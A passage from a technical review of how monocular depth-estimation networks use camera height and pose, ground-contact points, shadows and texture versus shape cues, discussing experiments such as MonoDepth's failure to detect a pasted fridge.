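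|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at car height | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 | +0.53 m | −0.63 m |
| Same, with true depths substituted | 34.8 | 70.0 | 39.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ground formula only | 1.0 | 26.6 | 5.4 | −0.80 m | +0.55 m |
| CHARM3R (average of both estimates) | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 | +0.07 m | −0.02 m |
| Trained at the height of the test | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 | +0.03 m | +0.03 m |

Detectors trained at the new heights did better there than the original detector did at its own height, so images from the new heights are not inherently harder. Substituting the true depths recovered far more of the lost accuracy than substituting the true sideways position, vertical position or size of the boxes, so depth was the largest source of error. The original detector placed objects too near when the camera was raised and too far when it was lowered, which also fits the position formula.

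The size of the error doesn't fit so well. Kumar and colleagues modelled their simulated data on nuScenes, a real driving dataset recorded with a camera 1.51 metres above the ground. If the simulated camera started at about that height, raising it by 0.76 metres should make a network with a fixed row-to-distance rule place a car 20 metres away at about 13 metres, an error of about 7 metres. The measured mean error was only 0.63 metres. That mean includes only objects that the detector also located well in the image, and errors in opposite directions cancel, but a tenfold difference suggests that the detector did not rely on the contact point's row alone. It may also have used apparent size, which hardly changes with camera height.

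Small depth errors can greatly lower a strict detection score. For a car 4 metres long facing the camera, a depth error of 0.63 metres reduces the overlap to 73% even if the box is otherwise perfect. With an overlap threshold of 50%, the ordinary detector's AP fell less steeply, from 76.5 to about 41 at both extremes.

Kumar and colleagues average two depth estimates that err in opposite directions. One branch of their network predicts depth in the usual way, and another finds the bottom of the object and applies the position formula with the camera's actual height. Averaging the two brought the mean error close to zero. AP rose at both extremes but stayed far below that of detectors trained at the right height, so individual depths must still have been wrong even though the errors cancelled on average.

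They also offer a proof that the ground formula overestimates distance when the camera rises, but it depends on a questionable approximation. The proof includes the increase in Y but treats the matching movement of the contact point as negligible. Applied exactly, the formula gives the right distance from any height, because Y and y − y<sub>h</sub> grow in the same proportion. The 0.55-metre overestimate in the table was measured, so it must have another cause. Perhaps the network, trained at only one camera height, does not move its predicted contact point far enough down the image.

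When Kumar and colleagues trained a detector on images from both the car height and the lowest height, it improved at the lowest height but still failed at truck height, which was not in the training data. They also tested a real change of camera, from nuScenes to a dataset recorded by a campus robot with a camera at 0.75 metres. AP for cars, at the 50% threshold, fell from 18.4 to 0.02, and their method raised it only to 0.30. The surroundings changed along with the height, and Kumar and colleagues attribute the very low scores to the difference between the datasets.

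### Moving between real driving datasets

Real datasets differ in camera, place and traffic all at once, but researchers can estimate the camera's share of the error by giving a network the camera's parameters and measuring how much the error falls. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) did this in *GVDepth*, using five driving datasets and several versions of a network. The baseline predicts depth directly. The focal version predicts depth for a standard focal length, then uses a formula to rescale it to the actual one. The vertical version predicts, for each pixel, the image row where the ground directly below that point in the scene would appear. It then converts this row to a depth in metres using the camera's focal length, height and pitch.

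| Trained on → tested on | Baseline AbsRel | Focal AbsRel | Vertical AbsRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → KITTI | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| KITTI → Argoverse | 0.463 | 0.105 | 0.147 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.134 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.083 |

The versions were almost equally accurate on KITTI. On other datasets, the baseline's error was several times larger. Accounting for camera parameters alone removed much of that increase, so unfamiliar streets cannot have been the main problem. Correcting the focal length was enough between KITTI and Argoverse. Waymo's cameras are mounted significantly higher than the others. Correcting the focal length made almost no difference when transferring from Waymo to KITTI, while the version with height and pitch more than halved the error. Correcting the focal length helped from KITTI to Waymo, but the version with height and pitch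 was more accurate.

Koledić and colleagues describe the focal version as using apparent size and suggest that it did badly on Waymo because a higher camera changes how large objects look. But the focal version differs from the baseline only in how it converts its output to metres, which does not require it to use size. It could equally have learned Waymo's relation between image row and distance, which would fail on KITTI's lower camera. The position formula predicts this failure, whereas a network that used apparent size should still have worked after the change of height.

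Koledić and colleagues also compared the two kinds of estimate at different distances, for networks trained on the DrivingStereo dataset and tested on KITTI. The vertical estimate was better close to the camera and the focal estimate was better in the middle range, as one would expect if errors in pitch grow with distance. At the farthest distances, however, the vertical estimate was better again. The researchers suspect this is because its output implicitly encodes the horizon level.

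### Camera poses in the training images

Indoors, people hold cameras at many heights and angles, so it is more useful for a network to learn to infer the camera's pose. Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes (2020) tested whether networks do this in *Camera Pose Matters*. They drew samples with different distributions of camera pose from InteriorNet, which contains rendered rooms, and ScanNet, which contains real ones. The natural samples kept each dataset's usual mix of poses. The uniform samples spread the poses evenly, which made rare views, such as steep downward ones, more common. The restricted samples included only images taken within 5 degrees of level and from a height of 1.45 to 1.55 metres. Each training sample had 10,000 images and each test sample had 1,000.

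| Training → test poses | InteriorNet AbsRel | InteriorNet, pose given | ScanNet AbsRel | ScanNet, pose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural → natural | 0.154 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.108 |
| Natural → uniform | 0.183 | 0.106 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| Restricted → restricted | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.169 |
| Restricted → natural | 0.265 | 0.264 | 0.317 | 0.301 |

Without pose information, error rose whenever the test included poses that were rare or missing in training. On InteriorNet, giving the network the camera's pitch, roll and height as an extra input removed the difference between the natural and uniform tests, which suggests that the unusual views were not inherently harder. On ScanNet, a gap remained, so something other than pose may also make those views difficult.

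The extra input was a map showing how far away the floor or ceiling would be at each pixel in an empty room. Zhao and colleagues trained another network on this map alone, without the photograph, and it still gave reliable depths for the floor. Feeding the full network a pose that was too low and tilted too far down made it predict shallower scenes, which shows that its output depended on the pose. The full network still did better than the version without pose information when the height was off by up to 0.3 metres or the pitch by up to 5 degrees.

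Giving the camera pose to networks trained on restricted samples hardly helped, because a network learns little about how to use an input that barely varies in training. Training on rotated copies of the images helped more. In *GenDepth*, Koledić and colleagues describe a similar risk when developers combine driving datasets. If all the snowy images come from one car, a network could learn to recognise snow and apply that car's camera height and pitch. It would then fail on snowy images from another car, even if it had seen that car's camera set-up in sunny weather.

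In a further test, Zhao and colleagues trained a depth network on the rendered rooms and applied it to the real ones, this time with a separate network estimating the pose from each photo. On the uniform sample, AbsRel fell from 0.298 without pose information to 0.273 with the estimated pose and 0.245 with the true one. The pose network had been trained on real photos from ScanNet's natural test sample, while the depth network had learned only from rendered images. The estimated pose may therefore have helped by adding knowledge that the depth network could not have learned from its training data, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that the depth network had failed to use pose information in the photos.

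Tilting an ordinary camera also changes what is in view, which makes the effect of pose hard to isolate. A 360-degree camera avoids this problem because it captures all its surroundings at any angle, so tilting it only moves things to other parts of the image. *Sphere-Depth* (2026) tested depth networks on such panoramas. Three of them, ACDNet, DepthAnywhere and BiFuse++, were most accurate near the upright position, coped well with moderate pitch and roll, and got worse towards the extremes. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) found that average error among recent models for ordinary photos was higher under camera roll than under pan and tilt.

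## Ground contact, shadows and unfamiliar objects

The position formula does not depend on what an object is, so a network that relies on vertical position should be able to place anything that stands on the road, even a kind of object absent from its training images. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this by pasting a fridge and a dog onto a KITTI street image and running MonoDepth on the result. In the same test, the depth map showed a car as an obstacle but showed flat road where the fridge and the dog stood.

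A little geometry shows how large the resulting errors are. Suppose an object stands Z metres away and the camera is Y metres above the road. A point on the object at height a appears f(Y − a) / Z pixels below the horizon. If the network gives that pixel the depth of bare road on the same row, the estimate is

**Ẑ = Z · Y / (Y − a)**

The depth estimate is correct at the base of the object and gets worse higher up. KITTI's camera is 1.65 metres above the road, so a fridge 15 metres away would get a depth of 15 metres at its base, 21.5 metres at a height of 0.5 metres, and 30 metres at a height of 0.825 metres. These are the depths of open road, so a vehicle that used this depth map to avoid obstacles would miss the fridge.

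### Finding the base and filling in the shape

To estimate an obstacle's depth correctly, a network must find the ground contact point, which gives the distance, and the outline, so that it can assign that distance to the whole object. Van Dijk and de Croon looked for the features that MonoDepth uses for these tasks.

Colour probably does not explain why MonoDepth missed the photographed fridge, since the network lost little accuracy on recoloured KITTI images. MonoDepth also did not need a familiar shape to detect an object. In their preprint, van Dijk and de Croon pasted two triangles into a street scene, one with the texture of a car and the other plain black, and MonoDepth detected both. Its distance estimates seemed to depend on the triangles' lowest points.

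They then removed parts of a car to see when it would vanish from the depth map. Cutting out the middle made no significant difference. With only its bottom and side edges left, the car still produced almost the same shape as the complete car, so MonoDepth must have filled in the interior. MonoDepth no longer detected the car as a car-shaped obstacle when its side or bottom edges were missing. When they removed only the bottom edge, the two sides remained as separate thin objects.

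The thin objects make sense if MonoDepth detects places where something meets the road. Each side of the car still touched the road, but nothing along the ground connected the two sides. This interpretation rests on only a few pictures, though, and van Dijk and de Croon did not measure the distances that MonoDepth estimated for the two sides.

### How dark and how thick the bottom edge must be

The conference version of the paper added a larger experiment on the bottom edge. Van Dijk and de Croon varied its brightness in eleven steps from black to white and its thickness from 0 to 15 pixels. They also tried filled shapes and shapes with a realistic texture. They repeated the tests on 60 background images, chosen so that the shape did not overlap any other car.

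They measured error as the difference between the estimated distance to each altered shape and the estimated distance to the complete, realistically textured one. An error of zero therefore means that the altered shape worked as well as the realistic one, whether or not the estimates were correct.

The edge had to be thick and dark for the network to detect the object. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick gave a mean error below 10%. The network did not detect objects with a white edge, even though its contrast with the road was similar. Black edges also gave smaller errors than edges with a realistic texture, and filled shapes did better than hollow ones. Van Dijk and de Croon suspect that filling a shape helps because it covers background edges that the network could mistake for the object's outline.

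They concluded that MonoDepth responds mainly to a dark colour and not to contrast or a recognisable texture. The white edge failed, so a difference in brightness from the road is not enough by itself. But the network could still be responding to an edge that is darker than the road around it, rather than to darkness itself. To tell these apart, they would have had to keep the edge at one brightness and vary the brightness of the road.

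The mean error also doesn't show how often detection failed. A mean of 10% could come from a modest error of 10% in every image, or from no error in 54 images and an error of 100% in the other six. In the second case, the network would have badly misplaced the obstacle in one street out of ten.

The 13-pixel threshold is unlikely to apply to cars at every distance. At KITTI's focal length of 721.5 pixels, 13 pixels span 27 centimetres at 15 metres, which is a plausible thickness for the dark gap and shadow under a car. At 30 metres the same gap would be only 6.5 pixels thick, yet MonoDepth gave sensible distances for cars pasted at up to three times their original distance. The threshold probably depends on the object's size or its position in the image.

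### Adding a shadow to the fridge and the dog

As a last test, van Dijk and de Croon painted a black shadow under the fridge and the dog. MonoDepth now detected both, but the fridge appeared in the depth map only up to the horizontal edge between its two doors.

With the shadow, MonoDepth therefore found the fridge's base but filled in only part of its outline. MonoDepth may fill in an object upwards from its base until it reaches a strong horizontal edge. However, it does not stop at such edges on a car, for example the one below the rear window. It may have learned which edges belong inside a car, in which case filling in the outline depends more on familiarity with the object than finding the base does. A test with one fridge is not enough to establish this.

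The result also changes the explanation for the original failure. In TU Delft's news item about the preprint, de Croon says that the pasted white fridge did not contrast enough with the road, and suggests adding low-contrast conditions to the training set. The later bottom-edge experiment suggests that, if a white edge fails despite good contrast, the training images should instead include objects with pale bases and no shadow, even ones that stand out clearly from the road.

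MonoDepth may have failed the fridge test more because the picture was artificial than because the object was unfamiliar. A real fridge standing on a road in daylight would cast some shadow, and the pasted one had none. The shadow test supports this explanation, because the network found objects that were just as unfamiliar once they had shadows. It is unclear whether a real fridge's shadow would be thick and dark enough, since a fridge has almost no gap underneath.

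Of these tests, only the bottom-edge experiment has quantitative results. The tests with the fridge and dog, the triangles, the removed parts and the added shadow each rely on one or a few example images. All of these tests used only MonoDepth. The other three networks relied on vertical position in the same way, but van Dijk and de Croon did not test whether they also needed a dark edge to find the contact point.

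### Why a dark underside predicts a car

Van Dijk and de Croon found a shadow under almost every car in KITTI's images, as expected in daytime recordings. Little light reaches the narrow gap between a car's floor and the road, so the gap stays dark even under an overcast sky, when there are no sharp shadows elsewhere. Car paint varies from white to black, but the strip below the bumper is nearly always dark, and it lies exactly where the network needs to measure vertical position.

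Relying on a dark underside is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. It works for cars in daylight, but the position formula requires only a contact point, whatever its brightness. The shortcut could fail for a pale box lying flat on the road, or when light reaches the underside, for example from headlights at night or a low sun behind the camera. These are predictions from the bottom-edge result, and van Dijk and de Croon did not test them. Nor did they report whether MonoDepth detects false obstacles where the road itself has a dark patch, such as a tar repair or the shadow of a tree.

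*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) identified three main groups of depth-related features in DINO, a newer image model that had no explicit 3D training. One group responds to soft lighting gradients and cast shadows. This is evidence that DINO represents shadows, but not that a depth network built on it would miss an object that had no shadow.

### Ground contact as a training rule

MonoDepth learned to rely on ground contact from its training data. Other researchers have since built ground contact into training deliberately, because most objects in traffic stand on the road.

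The 3D detector in *MonoGround* (2022), an early example, assumes that objects lie on the ground. It treats the bottom face of each labelled 3D box as part of the ground plane. Each line of sight meets that plane at a single point, so the depth there is unambiguous. The method also provides many more depth values per object for training than earlier detectors had, and it needs no laser scanner.

Moon, Gonzalez Bello and colleagues (2023), in *From-Ground-To-Objects*, used the same idea to correct the errors that moving traffic causes when a network is trained on video. In a 3D reconstruction, a car placed too far away appears below the road, and one placed too near appears above it.

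Their method first removes all cars, bicycles and pedestrians from the loss that compares neighbouring frames, whether or not they are moving. A second loss then supplies the missing guidance. For each pixel in row i and column j, it penalises the difference in disparity from the pixel directly below,

**|d(i, j) − d(i + 1, j)|**

and it weights this difference 100 times more heavily inside an object than outside. Each pixel of a car is thus tied to the one beneath it, down to the road at the bottom. The road does not move, so the network can learn its depth from the video in the usual way, and the car takes on the depth of the road where it stands. A separate segmentation network marks the objects during training, but the depth network does not need these masks afterwards.

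Moon and colleagues tested each step on Cityscapes with Monodepth2, a successor to MonoDepth.

| Training | AbsRel, whole image | AbsRel, cars, bicycles and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Original Monodepth2 | 0.125 | 0.185 |
| Objects removed from the frame comparison | 0.119 | 0.160 |
| Same, with the ground-contact loss | 0.104 | 0.125 |
| Further training with objects restored to the frame comparison | 0.145 | 0.303 |
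| Same, but held close to the ground-contact estimates | 0.102 | 0.119 |

The ground-contact loss accounts for more of the improvement on objects than removing the faulty training signal does. The improvement also reflects better placement of objects relative to the road, because Moon and colleagues fitted one scale factor to each depth map before scoring it, and a single factor cannot move a floating car onto the ground. The gain was smaller on KITTI, which has fewer moving objects in its training scenes. There, AbsRel on objects fell from 0.192 to 0.183 after both stages of training.

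The rule fails when another object hides the base. If a car stands in front of a bus, the lowest visible pixels of the bus border the car rather than the road, so the loss gives the bus the same depth as the car. The loss also flattens objects whose depth changes from bottom to top, such as a car with a long bonnet seen from the front. The further training was meant to fix both problems by bringing back the comparison between frames.

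In a doctoral thesis, Li also assumes that moving objects have the same depth as the points where they touch the ground, but builds this assumption into the network itself. A module repeatedly passes features of the ground to the objects standing on it while the network computes the depth map.

### Constraining the ground and leaving objects free

In 2024, Cecille, Duffner and colleagues, in *GroCo*, applied a constraint to the ground alone. Their network receives the photograph together with a map G of how far away flat ground would be at each pixel, calculated from the camera's height and angle. It predicts its own depth D̂ and an attention value α between 0 and 1, and combines them as

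**D = (1 − α) · D̂ + α · G**

The network uses the calculated ground depth where α is close to 1 and its own prediction where α is close to 0. During training, one loss penalises α²|D̂ − G|, so the network must either match the ground depth or lower α there. A second loss requires a minimum area of ground, which prevents the network from setting α to zero everywhere. The frame comparison then extends the scale from the road to the rest of the scene, giving depth in metres without depth labels.

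On ordinary KITTI images, GroCo was barely better than a baseline that learned its scale from the camera's height, with an AbsRel of 0.089 against 0.092. The gap grew when Cecille and colleagues rotated the view, with errors of 0.086 against 0.145 for 5 degrees of pitch and 0.101 against 0.140 for 5 degrees of roll. Both methods had trained on rotated images, but GroCo also received a ground map that matched each rotation. The results therefore show the value of a known camera pose more than an improved ability to find where objects touch the road. When the researchers pitched the camera the other way, the ground went out of view and GroCo stopped working.

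Cecille and colleagues also compared their attention maps with those of GEDepth, an earlier method trained on measured depth. GEDepth often marked the lower parts of obstacles as ground. They consider this harmless because other parts of that network can compensate. The error is also small close to the contact point. By the formula for a missed object, a point 10 centimetres up a car differs in depth from the road in the same image row by about 6%.

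### Objects that do not touch the ground

A network that treats the lowest visible edge of an object as its contact point will place a raised object too far away. The formula for the missed fridge applies here, with a as the height of the object's lower edge. A barrier arm one metre above the road and 15 metres away would appear 38 metres away. If the lower edge is at or above the camera's height, as with a traffic light, it lies on or above the horizon and the formula gives no usable distance.

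The 2019 experiment provides some indirect evidence of this behaviour. Its oversized cars could also be interpreted as normal-sized cars floating above the road, but all four networks placed them roughly as if they stood on the road. Testing objects that are actually in the air would provide stronger evidence.

The gains from ground-contact training do not show how well it handles raised objects. Moon and colleagues scored cars, bicycles and pedestrians in ordinary traffic, nearly all of which touch the road, so a rule that misplaced raised objects would barely have changed the results. Their loss also covers only those classes, so it would not improve depth predictions for a fridge on the road or a barrier arm, though it would not pull the arm to the wrong depth either. GroCo is safer in principle, because the network can lower its attention on a raised object and predict its depth without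 the ground constraint, but that prediction must then rely on other information.

GVDepth, the method that predicts where the ground below each pixel would appear, handles raised objects differently. For a traffic light 5 metres up and 30 metres away, the correct answer with KITTI's camera is a row 39.7 pixels below the horizon, even though the light itself is 80.6 pixels above it. The geometry is sound, but nothing at the light marks that row, and the network has to infer it from the pole or the surroundings. Koledić and colleagues therefore combine this estimate, D<sub>Y</sub>, with their focal-length-based one, D<sub>F</sub>, using the uncertainty σ that the network predicts for each:

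**D = (σ<sub>Y</sub> D<sub>F</sub> + σ<sub>F</sub> D<sub>Y</sub>) / (σ<sub>Y</sub> + σ<sub>F</sub>)**

If the estimate from vertical position is 40 metres and is three times as uncertain as the other estimate of 30 metres, the combined estimate is 32.5 metres. The network can therefore give less weight to vertical position where there is no clear contact with the ground, provided that it predicts higher uncertainty there.

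Standard driving datasets contain little ground that breaks these methods' assumptions. Kumar and colleagues, whose detector also uses a ground formula, acknowledge that real ground is not always flat, but note that it mostly is in KITTI and nuScenes. On a hill or ramp, the point where an object touches the ground can be visible and still appear on a different image row than it would on flat ground at the same distance.

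## Texture and shape

MonoDepth could miss an object that had no dark strip at its base, so its output depended on how surfaces looked as well as where objects stood. Researchers have also studied whether depth networks rely on the appearance of surfaces or the outlines of objects. Much of this work concerns texture, a term used in two senses.

A texture gradient is the depth cue given by a pattern, such as the bricks of a path, that looks finer with distance. Texture bias is a network's tendency to depend on local surface patterns more than on outline or shape. If the bricks in a photo were replaced with gravel that also looked finer with distance, a network that used only the gradient should give the same depths as before, but one that depended on the look of brick might not. If the gravel instead had the same grain all over the image, the gradient would be wrong too, and both networks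 could fail.

The idea of texture bias comes from image classification. A 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues made it popular, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) recount in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The experiment used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of a second kind. People mostly named the object by its shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly named it by its texture.

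### Recolouring KITTI

In the same year, van Dijk and de Croon tested how colour and texture affect MonoDepth by running it on four altered versions of KITTI images. One version is grayscale. A false-colour version keeps each pixel's brightness but takes its hue and saturation from KITTI's semantic maps, which give each class of object an artificial colour. The other two versions fill each object with a single colour, either the artificial colour of its class or the class's average real colour.

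| Images | AbsRel | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of true depth |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.124 | 84.1% |
| Grayscale | 0.130 | 83.1% |
| False colours | 0.128 | 81.6% |
| Flat semantic colours | 0.192 | 71.4% |
| Flat class-average colours | 0.244 | 69.1% |

Hue has little effect on MonoDepth's accuracy. Removing or scrambling it raised AbsRel by 5% at most, as long as the pattern of light and dark stayed the same. Replacing that pattern with flat colours raised AbsRel by 55% when the colours were artificial and by 97% when they were realistic. Van Dijk and de Croon take this difference as a sign that contrast between neighbouring regions matters more than correct colour. The average colours of roads, walls and cars are probably all rather grey, which would make their boundaries harder to detect.

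The flat versions remove much more than texture, so texture bias may not explain the larger errors. They have no shading, no lane markings and no edges inside objects, and two overlapping cars merge into one patch. They also lack the shadow under each car, because the shaded road takes the same colour as the rest of the road. MonoDepth could still detect a car with its middle cut out, so the missing shadows may have increased the errors more than the missing patterns inside cars did. Van Dijk and de Croon would have had to remove fine patterns but keep the shadows and shading to separate these explanations.

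MonoDepth got little useful information from the flat class-average images. It scored 69.1%, not far above the 63.8% of Godard and colleagues' baseline, which ignores the photograph, though the two scores come from different sets of KITTI images.

### Convolutional networks and transformers on stylized images

In *Deep Digging into the Generalization of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Bae, Moon and Im (2023) compared convolutional networks with transformers to examine whether texture bias explains why depth networks fail in unfamiliar places. A convolutional layer usually computes each output from a small neighbourhood of the image, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant parts. A transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, which lets each patch draw on information from all the others within a single layer.

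The three convolutional networks were Monodepth2, PackNet-SfM and R-MSFM6. The researchers built two more networks, one with a pure transformer encoder called ViT and a hybrid called MonoFormer, which passes the output of a convolutional network through four transformer layers. An encoder extracts features, which a decoder then turns into a depth map. All five networks learned from KITTI video without measured depth.

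Bae and colleagues then altered the 697 KITTI test images in three ways. A watercolour filter smooths away fine texture but keeps the colours. A pencil-sketch filter removes both texture and colour. Style transfer gives the scene the texture of another image. The table shows AbsRel, with the last column taken from an extended study that Bae published with Hwang and Im in the same year.

| Network | Type | Parameters | KITTI | Watercolour | Pencil sketch | Style transfer | Style transfer, extended study |
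|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Convolutional | 14.8M | 0.115 | 0.170 | 0.196 | 0.435 | 0.247 |
| PackNet-SfM | Convolutional | 128M | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.204 | 0.379 | 0.205 |
| R-MSFM6 | Convolutional | 3.8M | 0.112 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.394 | 0.294 |
| ViT | Transformer | 138M | 0.118 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.378 | 0.186 |
| MonoFormer | Hybrid | 159M | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.351 | 0.175 |

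ViT was the least accurate network on ordinary KITTI images but handled watercolours and sketches better than the convolutional networks did. Error rose by 70 to 94% from ordinary images to sketches for the convolutional networks, and by 45 to 47% for ViT and the one remaining network.

The style-transfer results are harder to interpret because the size of the transformers' advantage differs between the two papers. In the first paper, ViT and PackNet-SfM had nearly equal errors of 0.378 and 0.379. In the extended study, the error is about a quarter lower for R-MSFM6 and roughly half as large for the other four networks, and ViT clearly outperforms PackNet-SfM. Some other figures also changed. On ETH3D, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, Monodepth2's AbsRel is 1.007 in one paper and 0.449 in the other.

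Bae and colleagues also tested the networks on datasets that none of them had trained on. In the indoor scenes of SUN3D, AbsRel was between 0.466 and 0.554 for the convolutional networks, 0.289 for ViT and 0.245 for the hybrid. The results were similar on three other datasets, but Monodepth2 was slightly more accurate than ViT on the synthetic scenes of Scenes11. Bae and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely on texture and transformers on shape, and that relying on shape makes a depth network generalize better.

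Moving from streets to rooms changes the camera's height, tilt and lens and the layout of the scene, as well as the texture. Bae and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks still predicted the very distant regions typical of KITTI when given images of other kinds of scene. That error seems to come more from a memorised layout than from unfamiliar texture. Transformers may have done better because they relied less on the layout of a street.

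### What the similarity scores measure

To measure bias more directly, Bae and colleagues compared an encoder's features for pairs of images that shared either a shape or a texture. They calculated the correlation between the features for each of 697 pairs and added up the correlations, so the maximum score is 697.

| Network | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 273 | 411 |
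| PackNet-SfM | 75 | 144 |
| R-MSFM6 | 145 | 303 |
| ViT | 697 | 228 |
| MonoFormer | 334 | 275 |

The three convolutional networks scored higher for texture and the other two for shape, as Bae and colleagues expected. Within each group, however, the shape score does not reliably predict accuracy. MonoFormer had lower errors than ViT on every stylized and unfamiliar dataset, although its shape score is less than half of ViT's. PackNet-SfM has the lowest shape score of all five networks but was more accurate than Monodepth2 on four of the five unfamiliar datasets.

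ViT's perfect score is also suspicious. It means the correlation was practically 1 for every pair. Changing the texture may have had no effect on the features, but then ViT's error should not have risen on all three kinds of stylized image, unless the change reached the decoder by another route. Alternatively, the features may have hardly varied between images, regardless of their content. Comparing the features of unrelated images would have shown which explanation was correct.

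Bae, Hwang and Im (2023), in *A Study on the Generality of Neural Network Structures*, extended the comparison to 16 networks, including five trained with measured depth, and used a different score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). They passed a set of images through an encoder, first in their original form and then stylized. CKA compares how similar the features of each pair of original images are with how similar they are for the same pair stylized, after subtracting the averages.

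**HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)²**

**CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))**

CKA is close to 1 when stylizing the images preserves the pattern of similarities among them. Most transformers and hybrids had higher CKA than most convolutional networks.

The depth map may change even when CKA is high. If stylization doubled every feature, each entry in L would be four times the matching entry in K. The factor of four would cancel and CKA would be 1, but the decoder would receive doubled inputs and might produce quite different depths.

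Even if changing the texture left the encoder's features identical, this would show only that the encoder is robust to texture changes, not that the depth map depends on shape. A network that estimated distance purely from vertical position would be just as stable.

MonoViT, a transformer-based model with one of the highest CKA scores, did not generalize especially well. Its AbsRel on SUN3D was 0.372, compared with 0.254 for a convolutional network in the same study. It was also less accurate than that network on three of the other four unfamiliar datasets.

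### Different encoders with the same decoder

Besides their use of self-attention, the networks in the first paper differed in their decoders and in size, which ranged from 3.8 million to 159 million parameters. Size alone does not explain the results, since PackNet-SfM is nearly as large as ViT but had higher errors on sketches and in unfamiliar rooms. However, those two networks also differ in their decoders and pretraining.

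In the extended study, Bae and colleagues made a fairer comparison by replacing MonoFormer's encoder with five others while keeping the decoder and training procedure the same. All six versions started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. SLaK is also convolutional but has very large filters, up to 51 by 51. Twins combines attention within small areas with attention across the whole image, and RegionViT puts more emphasis on local attention. The table gives AbsRel, with night scenes from Oxford RobotCar and rainy scenes from a modified version of Cityscapes.

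| Encoder | Type | KITTI | Pencil sketch | Style transfer | SUN3D | ETH3D | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 0.111 | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.714 | 0.658 |
| SLaK | Convolutional | 0.117 | 0.268 | 0.224 | 0.379 | 0.386 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
| ViT | Transformer | 0.118 | 0.174 | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.249 | 0.935 | 0.803 |
| Twins | Transformer | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.232 | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
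| RegionViT | Transformer | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.242 | 0.358 | 0.364 | 1.067 | 0.798 |
| MonoFormer | Hybrid | 0.104 | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.869 | 0.788 |

With the same decoder and pretraining, the division between convolutional networks and transformers largely disappears. ConvNeXt did about as well as ViT on sketches and in SUN3D's rooms, and RegionViT did much worse than either. ConvNeXt also had the lowest errors of the six networks at night and in rain. None of them was much use at night, when RegionViT's AbsRel was worse than the 1 that a depth map of zeros would score.

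Bae and colleagues attribute texture bias to processing small areas separately and shape bias to self-attention across the whole image, and they accept that neither bias is built into a whole family of networks. RegionViT and ConvNeXt fit this explanation reasonably well, but SLaK does not. It had higher errors than ConvNeXt on every dataset in the table, although its far larger filters should make it less local.

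Another exception among the 16 networks is DIFFNet, a convolutional network that had an AbsRel of 0.157 on pencil sketches, lower than ViT's 0.174. MonoFormer had lower errors on all five unfamiliar datasets than GLPDepth, a transformer trained with measured depth, although Bae and colleagues single out GLPDepth as the best at generalizing. GLPDepth's results on stylized images may contain a copying error, because five of the six accuracy measures are identical for sketches and style transfer.

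### Does shape bias cause better generalization?

Among the six versions, those that better tolerated a change of texture also tended to work better in unfamiliar places. SLaK and RegionViT had the highest errors on sketches, SUN3D and ETH3D, and MonoFormer had the lowest on all three. But six networks is a small sample, and both abilities could come from something else, such as how well each encoder's pretrained features suit depth estimation. To show that shape bias is the cause, researchers would need to train copies of one architecture to different degrees of shape bias and check whether the more shape-biased copies are more accurate on unfamiliar scenes.

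Stylized images are also less informative about depth networks than about classifiers. A cat with an elephant's skin has two possible labels, so the label a classifier chooses shows whether it relied more on shape or texture. Repainting a street with another texture doesn't imply a second set of distances, so the only result is a higher or lower error, and a higher error could have several causes. Style transfer can alter shadows and outlines along with the texture, and because the algorithm doesn't account for distance, it can also disturb the texture gradient. A cleaner test would change a surface's material in a rendered scene while keeping the geometry and lighting the same.

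The claim about classification that inspired this work is disputed. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) adapted the 2019 images and procedure to resemble how psychologists test children, and found that networks preferred shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the competing texture in the 2019 images covered the background as well as the object and still contained pieces of outline. They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may classify by texture when the two cues conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, even if it relies mainly on shape in ordinary photos.

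Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time. A standard ResNet50, a convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape but keeps texture. People kept 76% in the shuffled condition. The researchers concluded that the network depended mostly on local shape.

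ResNet50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62% after the shuffling, close to the 64% for ViT. Changing the training alone closed most of the gap between the two architectures, so it is risky to credit self-attention for the results of depth networks that also differ in training. The evidence is indirect, because Burgert and colleagues tested only classifiers, and some training procedures include distortions that resemble their shuffling. Their test would also be hard to apply to depth networks, since shuffling the pieces of a scene changes the correct depth at each pixel.

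Burgert and colleagues also cite a study of ImageNet classifiers that found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts generalization. Another study they cite suggests that training on stylized images can make a classifier more robust for reasons unrelated to shape bias. So the causal claim has weak support even in classification, where researchers have studied the question for longer.

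### Painted surfaces and blank walls

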